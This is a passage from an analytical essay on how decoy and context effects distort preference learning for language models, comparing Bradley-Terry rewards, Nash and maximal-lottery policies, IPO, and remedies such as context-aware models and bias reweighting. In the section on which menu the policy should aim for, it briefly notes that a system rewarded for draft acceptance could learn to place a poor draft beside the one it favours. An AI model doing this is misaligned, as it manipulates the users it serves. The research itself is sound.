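| C | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| D | – | 0.317 |

T overtakes C once D makes up more than an eighth of the opponents, because T beats D by a much larger margin than C does. C still beats T.

A Bradley-Terry fit has the same problem, since its scores rank responses by Borda score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this happens because, at the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each response equals its actual average win rate. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the scores here are about 1.43 for T, 1.06 for C and 0 for D. These scores match every response's average win rate, but they imply that T beats C 59 percent of the time, when it actually does so 45 percent of the time.

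The Nash policy always gives C, with or without D. Against an opponent that gives T, C and D with probabilities a, b and d, a policy that always gives C has a win rate of

0.55a + 0.50b + 0.60d.

If response C beats every other response, a policy that always gives C wins more than half the time against any other policy. Every other policy therefore has a worst case below one half. Adding an option that loses to C doesn't change this, however badly that option loses to another response, T. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the general result for preferences without ties in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. A policy that always gives one response is a Nash policy if and only if that response beats every other, and it is then the only Nash policy.

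Bradley-Terry scores can also give this protection without a game. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the scores. The scores then rank responses by how many majority contests they win. C wins two contests, T wins one and D wins none, so C still ranks first.

### Fixed opponents and unfinished training

Working directly with pairwise probabilities is not enough to keep C on top. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which does without Bradley-Terry scores. It maximises the policy's win rate against a fixed behaviour policy μ, which generated the responses for comparison, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy is

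π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ) / τ).

P(y ≻ μ) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ, which makes it a Borda score with μ as the opponent. IPO therefore still depends on which other responses are in the data. The Nash objective differs because its opponent can adapt to the policy.

The next table compares the two objectives on the invented preferences, assuming that the reference model and the behaviour policy each give all available responses equal probability.

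| Objective | T's share when the menu is T and C | T's share when the menu is T, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent, τ = 0.1 | 38% | 68% |
| Nash, τ = 0.1 | 38% | 40% |
| Nash, no penalty | 0% | 0% |

With a fixed opponent, the policy shows a large decoy effect and violates regularity, even though the preference function never changes and contains no cycle. An experimenter who saw only the policy's answers could easily conclude that it had learned the effect from people.

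The penalty also introduces a small decoy effect into the Nash policy. It keeps the policy close enough to the reference model that D still appears about 4 percent of the time, and T benefits more than C from being compared with D. With τ above about 0.22, the Nash policy would give T more often than C. Liu and colleagues prove their theorem for the limit in which the penalty vanishes, so it does not cover a heavily penalised policy.

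Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to address overfitting rather than menu effects. The usual objectives use log-odds, so a small improvement on a near-certain win counts as much as a large improvement on an even contest, which can lead to overfitting. IPO uses plain probabilities instead, and this also weakens the decoy. If the policy maximised its average log-odds, T would overtake C once D made up about 7 percent of the opponents, compared with 12.5 percent under IPO.

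Munos and colleagues mention a later version of IPO that keeps updating the opponent during training and approximates the Nash policy. A toy calculation shows what can happen as the policy trains. T, C and D each start with probability one third. Every round multiplies each response's probability by e raised to its win rate against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

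T gains at first because it beats D so often, and its share peaks at 51 percent after eight rounds. By then D has almost disappeared. C slowly recovers, overtakes T in the thirteenth round and reaches 90 percent after nearly sixty. A developer who stopped after ten rounds would have a policy that favours T. Liu and colleagues note that developers normally stop fine-tuning before it converges, so real policies may still be partly influenced by options that the converged solution would ignore.

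### A decoy on the annotator's menu

If annotators also see D while they judge T against C, D makes T's strengths more obvious, and P(C ≻ T) falls from 0.55 to 0.45. T then beats C 55 percent of the time and D 95 percent of the time, so the Nash policy always gives T.

| What annotators saw when judging T against C | Policy's menu | Highest Borda score | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and C | T, C | C | C |
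| T and C | T, C, D | T | C |
| T, C and D | T, C | T | T |
| T, C and D | T, C, D | T | T |

The Nash policy changes when D is on the annotator's menu, but not when D is only on the policy's own menu. The calculation is the same in all four rows of the table, but developers feed a different number into it in the lower half than in the upper half. Filtering D out before training the policy does not bring C back, because D has already influenced the label for T against C. If annotators saw D in only some of the comparisons, the preference function would learn an average, and the policy would switch to T once D had appeared in more than half of them.

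Distorted labels do not always change the outcome. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games in which the payoff is some function Ψ of the true preference probability. They prove that such a game always selects the response that beats all others, when there is one, if and only if two conditions hold:

- Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) whenever t is one half or more;
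- Ψ(t) is less than Ψ(1/2) whenever t is less than one half.

This applies to errors in a learned preference function. The function can be wrong about every margin of preference as long as it has the right winner for every pair.

A decoy that reduced C's win rate against T from 70 to 60 percent would therefore leave the unpenalised Nash policy unchanged. A decoy that reduced it from 51 to 49 percent would replace C with T in every answer, as long as T also beat the remaining options. The damage depends on how many contests are close to 50 percent. Decoys in the original experiments with beers and cars raised the target's share by 9 points on average. A shift of that size in a pairwise probability could reverse only contests in which the target had more than 41 percent, and any effect on long texts is probably smaller.

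### Regularity can fail while preferences stay fixed

The Nash policy's choices can depend on the menu even when the annotators' judgments do not. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Adding scissors to a menu of rock and paper raises rock's share under the Nash policy from zero to one third, although paper still beats rock.

The same thing can happen to the target and competitor if D beats C 60 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. D still fits the usual definition of a decoy, since it is clearly inferior to T but not to C. The preferences now form a cycle in which C beats T, T beats D and D beats C.

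In a cycle of three, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins above one half are 0.10 for D over C, 0.45 for T over D and 0.05 for C over T, which add up to 0.60. T therefore gets 0.10/0.60, or 17 percent, C gets 75 percent and D gets 8 percent. Adding D raises T from zero to 17 percent because D beats C, and T beats D by a wide margin.

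Without ties or a penalty, regularity can fail in this way only if the larger menu contains a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that there must be a cycle when no response beats all the others, so a larger menu without a cycle has one response that beats all the others. If that response was already on the smaller menu, it had 100 percent of the probability there and keeps it. If it is new, every older response gets zero probability. No older response gains probability in either case.

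They also show that any Nash policy gives only responses from a top set, where every member beats every response outside the set. A new option that loses to every member of the top set therefore leaves the policy unchanged, even when the set contains a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives the example of summarising the French Revolution. No single summary is likely to beat all the others, but there might be a group of good summaries that each beat every summary outside the group.

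It is hard to tell how often real preferences have a single winner. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and only about 6 percent of the draws produced a cycle. With many responses, however, a single winner becomes unlikely. For three annotators, the probability of a winner is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely.

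This result assumes that annotators draw their rankings at random and that there is a limit to how much better one response can be than another. Nearly everyone would reject most of the text that a language model could produce, so the theorem probably applies more to the choice among many good answers than to the whole policy menu.

A developer who notices that rock's share has risen can check whether annotators' judgments are responsible by measuring P(rock ≻ paper) before and after scissors is added. If the probability has not changed, the judgments did not cause the rise. With real annotators, the developer needs fresh labels for the same pair under both conditions, because an old preference function will return the same number even if people's judgments have changed.

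### Five voters and three colours

In the simulation from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, adding an option reversed the choice of standard RLHF but not that of the maximal lottery. Of five invented voters choosing a favourite colour, two ranked red above green above blue, and three ranked blue above red above green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red has the highest Borda score because it wins 7 of the individual pairwise votes, compared with 6 for blue and 2 for green.

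To build each dataset, the researchers drew two colours at random, drew a voter, recorded which colour that voter preferred, and repeated this 2,048 times. They then trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to complete a sentence about its favourite colour. They trained one with standard RLHF, using a third copy as the reward model, and the other with a self-play algorithm that approximates the maximal lottery, or Nash policy. For the test of irrelevant alternatives, they removed green from both the rankings and the prompt.

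| Simulated voters | Standard RLHF | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, red and blue only | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| The same five voters, with green added | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | Always one colour (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory closely, but the setup made the task easy. The self-play model looked up the share of recorded votes for each pair of colours, so it did not have to learn a preference function from examples and apply it to new text. The researchers forced 10 percent of each training batch to be an even mix of the three colours, which kept the policy from dropping one too early. They also set the drift penalty for RLHF to zero, so the RLHF policy could move almost completely to one colour. A practical system with a penalty would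 probably show a weaker reversal.

The simulated voters compare red with blue the same way whether or not green is available. If one of the three blue voters instead preferred red whenever green was on the list, red would beat blue three to two and green five to none, so the maximal lottery would switch to red. The paper's discussion of limitations acknowledges that preferences can depend on context as well as on the prompt, giving the example of an answer that suits a comedy show but not a professional setting.

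The simulation with cyclic rankings also shows that the maximal lottery's output is not always stable. Two of the three voters prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue, and two prefer blue to red. Without green, the maximal lottery would always give blue, but with green present, the policy gave red about a third of the time. The researchers tested stability only with the five voters, where blue beats every other colour.

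### Independence of the rule and of the judgment

The paper concludes that maximal lotteries satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, in the sense used in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. This is a property of the rule that combines individual rankings. The collective preference between a and b must depend only on how each individual ranks a against b, so it must stay the same even if everyone changes their mind about c.

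Luce's IIA instead compares the odds between two options across menus. Because the two conditions share a name, two criticisms appear to contradict each other: Xu and colleagues use an example with cats, felines and dogs to criticise reward models for satisfying IIA, while the colour experiment's researchers criticise RLHF for violating it. An appendix to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* explains that both can be right, because Xu and colleagues mean Luce's condition.

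A pairwise preference function relies on yet another kind of independence, which concerns the annotator's judgment of one pair. The invented examples separate these requirements:

| Requirement | What stays fixed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the judgment: a third response does not change how annotators judge a pair | The prompt and the two responses | Seeing D lowers P(C ≻ T) from 0.55 to 0.45 |
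| Independence of the rule: a third response does not change the collective order of a pair | Each person's judgment of the pair | Adding D lifts T's Borda score above C's |
| Regularity of the policy: a new response does not raise an old one's share | The pairwise preference function | Adding scissors raises rock from 0 to 1/3 |

No voting rule can make people's judgments independent of the menu. Arrow's independence condition takes individual rankings as given and constrains only how a rule combines them. If D's presence changes how people compare C with T, the rule receives different rankings and may order C and T differently without violating the condition.

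Maximal lotteries satisfy Brandl and Brandt's version of Arrow's independence condition for lotteries. It requires that the collective preference between two lotteries over any subset of the options depend only on individual preferences between lotteries over that subset. Brandl and Brandt proved that, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, only one rule meets this condition while treating all voters alike and respecting unanimous preferences. That rule ranks the maximal lottery first.

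Rock-paper-scissors is compatible with this result. After scissors is added, the collective preference still favours paper over rock. Between two lotteries over only paper and rock, it also favours the one that gives paper more often. But the condition does not fix how often the policy gives rock when scissors is also available, so the rule can satisfy Arrow's kind of independence while its output violates regularity.

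### What else the Nash policy guarantees

The Nash policy has a guaranteed win rate of one half, but it may not give each response in proportion to its support. In the first example, 45 percent of people prefer T to C, but the Nash policy never gives T. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise probabilities can guarantee, in general, that the policy matches a chosen distribution reflecting the diversity of people's preferences. This holds even if the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model.

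Giving users several samples to choose from does not solve the problem either. If C beats every other response, ten samples from the Nash policy are ten copies of C, and a person who prefers T gains nothing from the extra nine. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that drawing more samples from the Nash policy does not achieve the paper's goal of universal alignment. A more varied set of samples might help, but it would give users a menu, and decoys and compromises could affect their choices too.

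The Nash policy does better on distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the chosen policy's average utility, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the chosen policy might deliver only half of the achievable utility. Halpern and colleagues report results for annotators who each choose by a Bradley-Terry model, where η measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in utility.

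When η is large and each annotator contributes one comparison, no method using this data can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. The Nash policy reaches this limit. This is a substantial advantage over standard reward learning without a drift penalty, which has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and a known upper bound that grows with η².

The proof assumes that each annotator has one fixed utility for each response. In the example, showing annotators D raised T's win rate against C from 45 to 55 percent, and no single set of utilities can produce both figures. The theorem still applies to whichever figure developers recorded, provided some set of fixed utilities fits all the data, but its distortion bound is then relative to those fitted utilities. If the annotators would have preferred C without the decoy, a policy that always gives T can meet the bound and still give them the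 response they like less.

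## Should context effects be modelled, corrected or held constant?

If a decoy has changed the labels, developers have to alter the preference function or the data it learns from, because a better training objective will not undo the change. They can include the menu in the function's input, treat the decoy's influence as an error and reduce it, or collect all their labels under the same conditions.

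### Scores that depend on the other options

Seshadri and colleagues begin with a model that can represent any pattern of choice. It gives each option x a separate utility u(x | C) in every menu C and applies Luce's formula to those utilities. They then split each utility into a sum:

u(x | C) = v(x) + (effect of each other option on x) + (joint effect of each pair of other options on x) + …

Keeping only v(x) gives the ordinary model with one score per option, which satisfies IIA. Their context-dependent utility model also keeps the effects of single options but drops all the joint effects. After some rearrangement, it needs one number u_xz for each ordered pair, describing how z's presence changes the appeal of x. An option's score is the sum of these numbers over the rest of the menu:

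A model can represent context effects by letting each option's score depend on the other options in the menu. The probability of choosing x from menu C is then P(x | C) = e^S(x) / (sum of e^S(y) over all y in C), where S(x) = sum of u_xz over every z in C except x, and u_xz is the amount that z's presence adds to x's score.

The earlier invented example, in which a 900-word answer helped a 300-word one overtake a 100-word one, shows how this works. The numbers below reproduce all the pairwise probabilities and the shares in the menu of three:

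| Answer | Effect of the 100-word answer | Effect of the 300-word answer | Effect of the 900-word answer | Total score | Share of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (100 words) | – | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| y (300 words) | 0.51 | – | 1.73 | 2.24 | 0.50 |
| z (900 words) | 0 | 1.32 | – | 1.32 | 0.20 |

With only x and y on the menu, x scores 0.92 and y scores 0.51, which gives x 60 percent of the choices. Adding the 900-word answer to the menu raises x's score by 0.81 and y's by 1.73, so y then scores higher than x.

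For two options, the formula reduces to P(x | {x, y}) = σ(u_xy − u_yx). This difference can take any value for any pair, so the formula can represent any pairwise preference function. But pairwise choices identify only the difference, not u_xy and u_yx separately. Subtracting 0.51 from both u_xy and u_yx, and 0.92 from both u_yz and u_zy, leaves every pairwise probability the same but changes the shares in the menu of three to 47, 32 and 21 percent, exactly as Luce's formula predicts. Both sets of numbers fit pairwise labels equally well, although only the original set contains a compromise effect.

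Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of two suitable sizes, such as all the pairs and all the triples, are enough to determine the model. For ten responses to one prompt, that means 45 pairs and 120 triples. A version with fewer parameters describes each option with two vectors, one for how other options affect it and one for how it affects them. In principle, a language model could compute both vectors for a response that no annotator has seen.

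A developer with labels from menus of different sizes can at least check whether modelling context effects is worth the extra complexity. Seshadri and colleagues test this by comparing the fit of their model with that of Luce's formula. On synthetic data that satisfied IIA, their test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5 percent of the time, as a test at the 5 percent level should. A similar test based on the unrestricted model rejected IIA far too often.

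### Models with fewer or more assumptions

Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, need no fitted parameters at all once each option's attributes have values. They borrow from neuroscience the idea that the brain encodes a quantity a relative to another quantity b, as a/(a + b). The value of option x in menu X is then

V(x; X) = sum over attributes n and other options y of xₙ / (xₙ + yₙ).

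Suppose answer A scores 9 for clarity and 3 for thoroughness, and answer B scores 5 for both. Against B alone, A is worth 9/14 + 3/8 = 1.02, and B is worth 5/14 + 5/8 = 0.98, so an annotator who follows the formula chooses A. A third answer, C, scores 1 for clarity and 7 for thoroughness. Comparison with C adds 9/10 + 3/10 = 1.20 to A and 5/6 + 5/12 = 1.25 to B. The totals are 2.22 for A, 2.23 for B and 1.55 for C, so the annotator now chooses B, the middle option. A is far clearer than B, but both are so much clearer than C that A's extra clarity adds little to its total in the comparison with C.

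With two attributes and only two options, the formula always favours the option with the larger product of attribute values (here 27 for A and 25 for B). Pairwise choices therefore follow a single score and do not reveal the compromise effect. With three attributes, the formula can also produce cycles in which an option beats any rival it surpasses on two of the three. Landry and Webb cite a 1954 experiment by Kenneth May in which 17 of 62 people made choices among hypothetical spouses that formed such a cycle, and nobody's choices formed the opposite one.

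The basic formula robustly predicts the ordinary decoy effect, so it has trouble explaining evidence of the reverse, such as the bottled water that reduced choices of the brand it resembled. It also requires a number for every attribute, and nobody knows how to divide ordinary prose into attributes with agreed values.

*Decision Forest* (Chen and Mišić, 2019) models customers as a mixture of types. Each type follows a decision tree, checking whether particular products are on the menu before picking one. Chen and Mišić prove that any choice model can be written as a mixture of such types.

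A well-known classroom experiment by Dan Ariely illustrates the need to account for context effects. Of 100 students, 68 chose an internet-only subscription to *The Economist* for $59, and 32 chose print and internet for $125. When the menu also included print alone for $125, nobody took it, but 84 chose print and internet. A mixture of three types would reproduce these figures: 16 percent always choose internet-only, 32 percent always choose the combined subscription, and 52 percent choose the combined subscription only if print alone is also on the menu.

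Decision forests predicted held-out supermarket sales better than several standard models. But shops sell the same products week after week. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so a tree that checks for one particular answer would be of little use on the next prompt.

### Which menu should the policy aim for?

Even with a perfect model of menu effects, we would still have to decide what to train the policy to do. A chatbot usually shows the user one answer. The context-dependent utility model scores an answer by summing over the other options, so every answer shown alone scores zero.

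Training on v(x) instead would mean relying on values that depend on a convention. Seshadri and colleagues describe v(x) as the option's intrinsic contribution, but they separate it from the effects of other options by requiring each option's effects on the others to sum to zero. A different convention would imply exactly the same choices but different values of v(x), so the data cannot determine how much of an answer's appeal comes from the answer itself.

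The developer could also use the preference from a menu of two, as the Nash objective does, or average over larger menus, which requires choosing weights. Neither approach uses the user's actual menu, which contains one answer. Ratings of single answers come closer, although Hsee's experiments showed that they can reverse side-by-side preferences.

The best case for a menu model is a product that shows users several drafts, because the model can predict which one they will pick. But if the system earns a reward whenever someone accepts a particular draft, it could learn to place a poor one beside it, which would be manipulation. The same technique can increase a firm's sales. Chen and Mišić developed their model to help firms decide which products to offer, and the extra subscription in their example raises revenue from $80.12 to $114.44 per customer. They also report that the retailer Williams-Sonoma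 nearly doubled sales of a $275 bread machine by adding a $429 one that few people bought.

### Stating the context in words

Some context applies to the user as well as the annotator. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues) proposes writing such information down and giving it to the preference model along with the prompt.

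They show that the model's error has two sources. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two responses to prompt x, and let Δ_z be that difference in context z. A hat marks the model's estimate. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ sum over z of p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + sum over z of |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

The first sum is the error in judging responses when the context is known, and the second is the error in guessing the context. More detailed contexts tend to make responses easier to judge but the context itself harder to guess. In the extreme case where the context is "the preferred response is y", all of the error would come from guessing the context.

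To test the judging, they used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response depends on whether the writer wants nutritional and historical facts or an account of the effects on the food industry. Without a stated context, a model can only guess. The table gives each model's agreement with the labels:

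| Model | Short criterion, not shown | Short criterion, shown | Longer scenario, shown | Other researchers' system prompts, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model after training on stated contexts | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The gain in the last column is the most informative, because those examples came from a different dataset. The near-perfect scores come from test examples generated the same way as the training data, and Pitis and colleagues designed them to be easy to judge once the context was known.

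Models can also ignore the context. When Pitis and colleagues instructed models to favour bad answers, the models' agreement with people's ordinary preferences in Chatbot Arena should have fallen well below 50 percent. The model they trained still agreed 52 percent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, but a developer would need to repeat this check on a newer model before trusting it.

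Guessing an unrecorded context is harder. For Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 read the prompt and both answers and wrote a plausible context, which raised the trained model's agreement only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had preferred, agreement rose to 90.9 percent, but the context could then reveal the label. Inferring the context from several of one person's labels works better. In a test with five invented user profiles, agreement rose from 53 percent without a profile to 76 percent with one inferred from 32 labels, close to the 80 percent with the true profile.

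Pitis and colleagues draw on Amartya Sen's distinction between basic value judgments, which are meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic ones, which are not. Most annotations are probably non-basic, and the circumstances that could reverse them are often ones the user would accept as reasons. But some are circumstances a user would not mention to a chatbot, such as having just read three rambling answers. A developer could record that circumstance as an input, but would still have to decide what to enter for users who had read nothing beforehand.

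### Giving suspect labels less weight

Correction treats a context effect as an error in the label. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from a Bradley-Terry formula with an added number β, which describes how reliably annotators pick the response with the higher score:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(β [r(y) − r(y')]).

Developers normally use the same β for every label. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each:

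β = σ(k (θ − D)).

Here D is a language-model judge's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls as D rises past θ. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for instance, β is 0.95 for a label with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8.

In the Linda problem, one of their examples, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda, and most think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question, so an annotator who avoids this error keeps nearly full weight.

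The researchers took questions from two collections designed to elicit known biases and paired an unbiased answer with a biased one. They simulated biased annotators, rather than using human labels, by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral 7B. On 2,900 test questions from the larger collection, the fine-tuned model gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before fine-tuning. With the same β for every label, the figure was about 1.7 percent.

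A uniform β could hardly have helped, since it mostly stretches or shrinks all the scores together. Separate values help by changing how much each label counts. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, the unbiased answer scores higher only if the judge gives its label more than three times the weight of a biased one.

The results depended heavily on how good the judge was. For the 21 types of bias where it was right more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points relative to training with a fixed β. For the four types where it did little better than chance, accuracy improved by at most 1 point. The baselines used fixed and random values of β, so they do not show how much the annotators' labels added to the judge's own verdicts.

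This method would miss many menu effects because the judge is given only the prompt, the two responses and the choice. If a third response influenced the annotator but is missing from the record, the judge cannot detect its influence.

It is harder to decide what to correct towards. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that bias can obscure. Probability theory gives the right answer to the Linda problem, but it can't determine whether a 100-word answer is better than a 300-word one. Treating a choice between two answers as true and a choice among three as biased assumes that pairs are neutral, but each answer in a pair also affects how people see the other.

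The same question arises when developers reweight labels for a pairwise preference function. In the earlier example, y won 80 percent of 300 comparisons made after rambling answers and 40 percent of 100 made after terse ones, so the function learned that y wins 70 percent of the time. If a developer decides that the rambling answers distorted people's judgment and gives those labels a tenth of their weight, the estimate falls to (30 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.40)/130, or 49 percent. This correction changes the winner, but the labels alone give no reason to distrust one group more than the other.

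Whether developers may overrule annotators in this way depends on why they consulted them. Coyne describes some annotators as extending the developers' own judgment, and developers can freely overrule these. Others provide evidence, such as whether an answer is true, and better evidence can justify discounting their reports. But annotators may also have some authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system behaves. Their choices then give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree, and a judge's suspicion of bias is a weak ground for setting those choices aside. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is much stronger for the Linda problem than for decoys in prose.

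### Keeping the conditions the same

Developers can avoid some of these decisions by controlling how they collect labels. They can use one question and one layout, show two responses at a time, and randomise which response is on the left. They can also start every session with the same practice pairs, to give annotators a similar background, and avoid showing consecutive pairs from the same prompt. These steps take less work than collecting choices from every triple.

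They might also use a response format that is less sensitive to context. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, published in *Management Science*, compared choices with prices in 22 studies. Some participants chose an option, while others stated the most they would pay for each option or, if they already owned it, the least they would accept for it. The researchers counted the option a participant priced higher as the preferred one and excluded ties.

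| Options | Change in context | Preferred the target: choice | Preferred the target: price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Decoy added | 33% → 63% | 2% → 6% |
| Apartments with different renovation dates and commutes | Third apartment added | 19% → 43% | 44% → 39% |
| Apartments with different distances to a supermarket and commutes | Third apartment added | 49% → 65% | 48% → 57% |
| Lottery tickets | Give one up instead of acquiring one | 89% → 55% | 91% → 92% |

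In the restaurant study, the decoy had a large effect on choices but no significant effect on prices. This comparison alone is hard to interpret because the prices were already so lopsided. In the first apartment study, the prices were well away from 0 and 100 percent and still showed no decoy effect. The third apartment in that study was slightly better than the target on one attribute but had a much longer commute. This also made the target the middle option, so the study was partly a test of the compromise effect.

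The researchers suggest that a question about money prompts people to think of prices outside the experiment, so the other options on the page influence them less. Asking about money should help only if at least one attribute affects market prices. The second apartment study supports that condition. Neither attribute had much to do with rents, and the third apartment shifted prices by 9 points. That shift was only marginally significant, but it did not differ reliably from the 16-point shift in choices. The disease problem gave a similar result with 203 people. The risky programme was favoured by 63 percent when the description mentioned deaths and 29 percent when it mentioned lives saved, and there was no sign that the wording mattered less to people who allocated a budget than to those who chose.

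Asking annotators what they would pay for an answer would probably not remove context effects, since clarity and warmth have no familiar market price. Rating answers on another common scale might work. In one study, adding a third apartment raised the share of choices going to the apartment it was meant to favour from 62 to 80 percent. It had no significant effect when people stated how many hours of community service they would do in exchange for each apartment. Annotators could perhaps estimate how many minutes they would need to correct each answer, but nobody knows whether that would protect their judgments from context effects in the same way.

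Changing the format can also change the preference being measured. In the restaurant study, a third of those who chose without a decoy picked the nearer restaurant with four stars, but almost everyone priced the more distant one with five stars higher. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews many similar cases. In one, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino were offered a bet with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and another with a 2/12 chance of winning 79. They chose each about equally often, but set a higher selling price for the riskier bet about 88 percent of the time. One explanation is that a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize.

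A dataset that mixed choices and prices could contain a cycle that neither format produced alone. Suppose someone chooses the safer of two bets over the riskier one but asks $4 for the safer and $6 for the riskier. If the developer treats each bet as equivalent to its price, the riskier bet ranks above the safer one by price and below it by choice. Slovic reports that when he, Tversky and Kahneman investigated such reversals, 10 percent involved intransitive preferences and the other 90 percent came from differences between choosing and pricing. Using one format throughout would remove the apparent cycles in that 90 percent.

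Holding the format constant would not show which format is right. In another study that Slovic reviews, people compared two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67 percent favoured the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing cost or number of casualties to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4 percent would choose that programme. An organisation that always used one of these methods would get consistent labels, but which programme the majority favoured would depend on the method.

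Keeping labelling conditions strictly uniform also prevents a developer from measuring how much the question and the practice pairs affect the labels. To measure this, the developer could randomly assign a small part of the labelling to different conditions and keep those labels out of the training data.

### Is menu dependence a mistake?

Whether developers should try to remove a menu effect depends on whether the people who show it are making an error. Luce and Raiffa's diner made no error in taking the snails on the menu as evidence of a good cook. The economist Emir Kamenica's theory of contextual inference, which Landry and Webb mention, describes consumers who learn something from what a firm offers for sale. Sen also defended some menu-dependent choices with cases like the polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. The guest has a consistent aim, but whether a slice is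 the largest depends on the others on the plate.

A fixed utility function over outcomes can still describe the guest if "the largest slice" and "a medium slice" count as different outcomes, even when the cake is the same. But redescribing the options this way needs independent support, such as evidence that the guest cares about manners, because otherwise any choice could be made to look consistent. Most users don't care whether an answer looked better because it appeared beside a worse one, so redescribing answers in those terms lacks that support.

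Supplying the information separately is a direct test of whether it explains a context effect. If the diner already knows that the cook is excellent, snails on the menu should no longer affect the order. If annotators prefer y to x after a third response reveals an error in x, telling everyone about the error should have the same effect, and the third response should then make no further difference. Any remaining effect is harder to defend. The test also suggests giving all annotators the relevant facts before they compare the answers, as a practical remedy.

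In the willingness-to-pay studies, adding a restaurant decoy did not change what people would pay for a meal. It should have if the decoy revealed something about the meal's value, so the result counts against an informational explanation in that case, though not conclusively, because people who think about market prices may need less information from the menu. For the apartments whose attributes had little to do with rents, the extra option may have influenced prices too.

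Both sides of this argument assume that people already have preferences, which the menu either informs or distorts. Slovic doubts this for complex and unfamiliar choices, where he thinks people often construct a preference while answering. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires, in which one calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks research on preferences best supports the third umpire's view.

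The evidence does not require such a strong conclusion for every choice. Slovic notes that some researchers eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These conditions may have helped people discover what they wanted all along, or just taught them to be consistent. Many comparisons in annotation are also much easier than choosing between gambles. For example, annotators do not need to construct a preference to reject an answer that gets a simple fact wrong.

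Where annotators construct their preferences, there is no true preference for a correction to recover. A menu model can describe how preferences vary, and a fixed procedure can make people construct them the same way each time, but developers still have to defend the procedure. Slovic describes a similar proposal for surveys that put a price on environmental protection. The designers would work as "architects" of people's values, not as "archaeologists" uncovering them, and would help people break a decision into parts and weigh each one explicitly. Annotators comparing two chatbot answers might check the facts, consider what the user needs, and see the answers in both orders before deciding whether the extra detail is worth the extra length.
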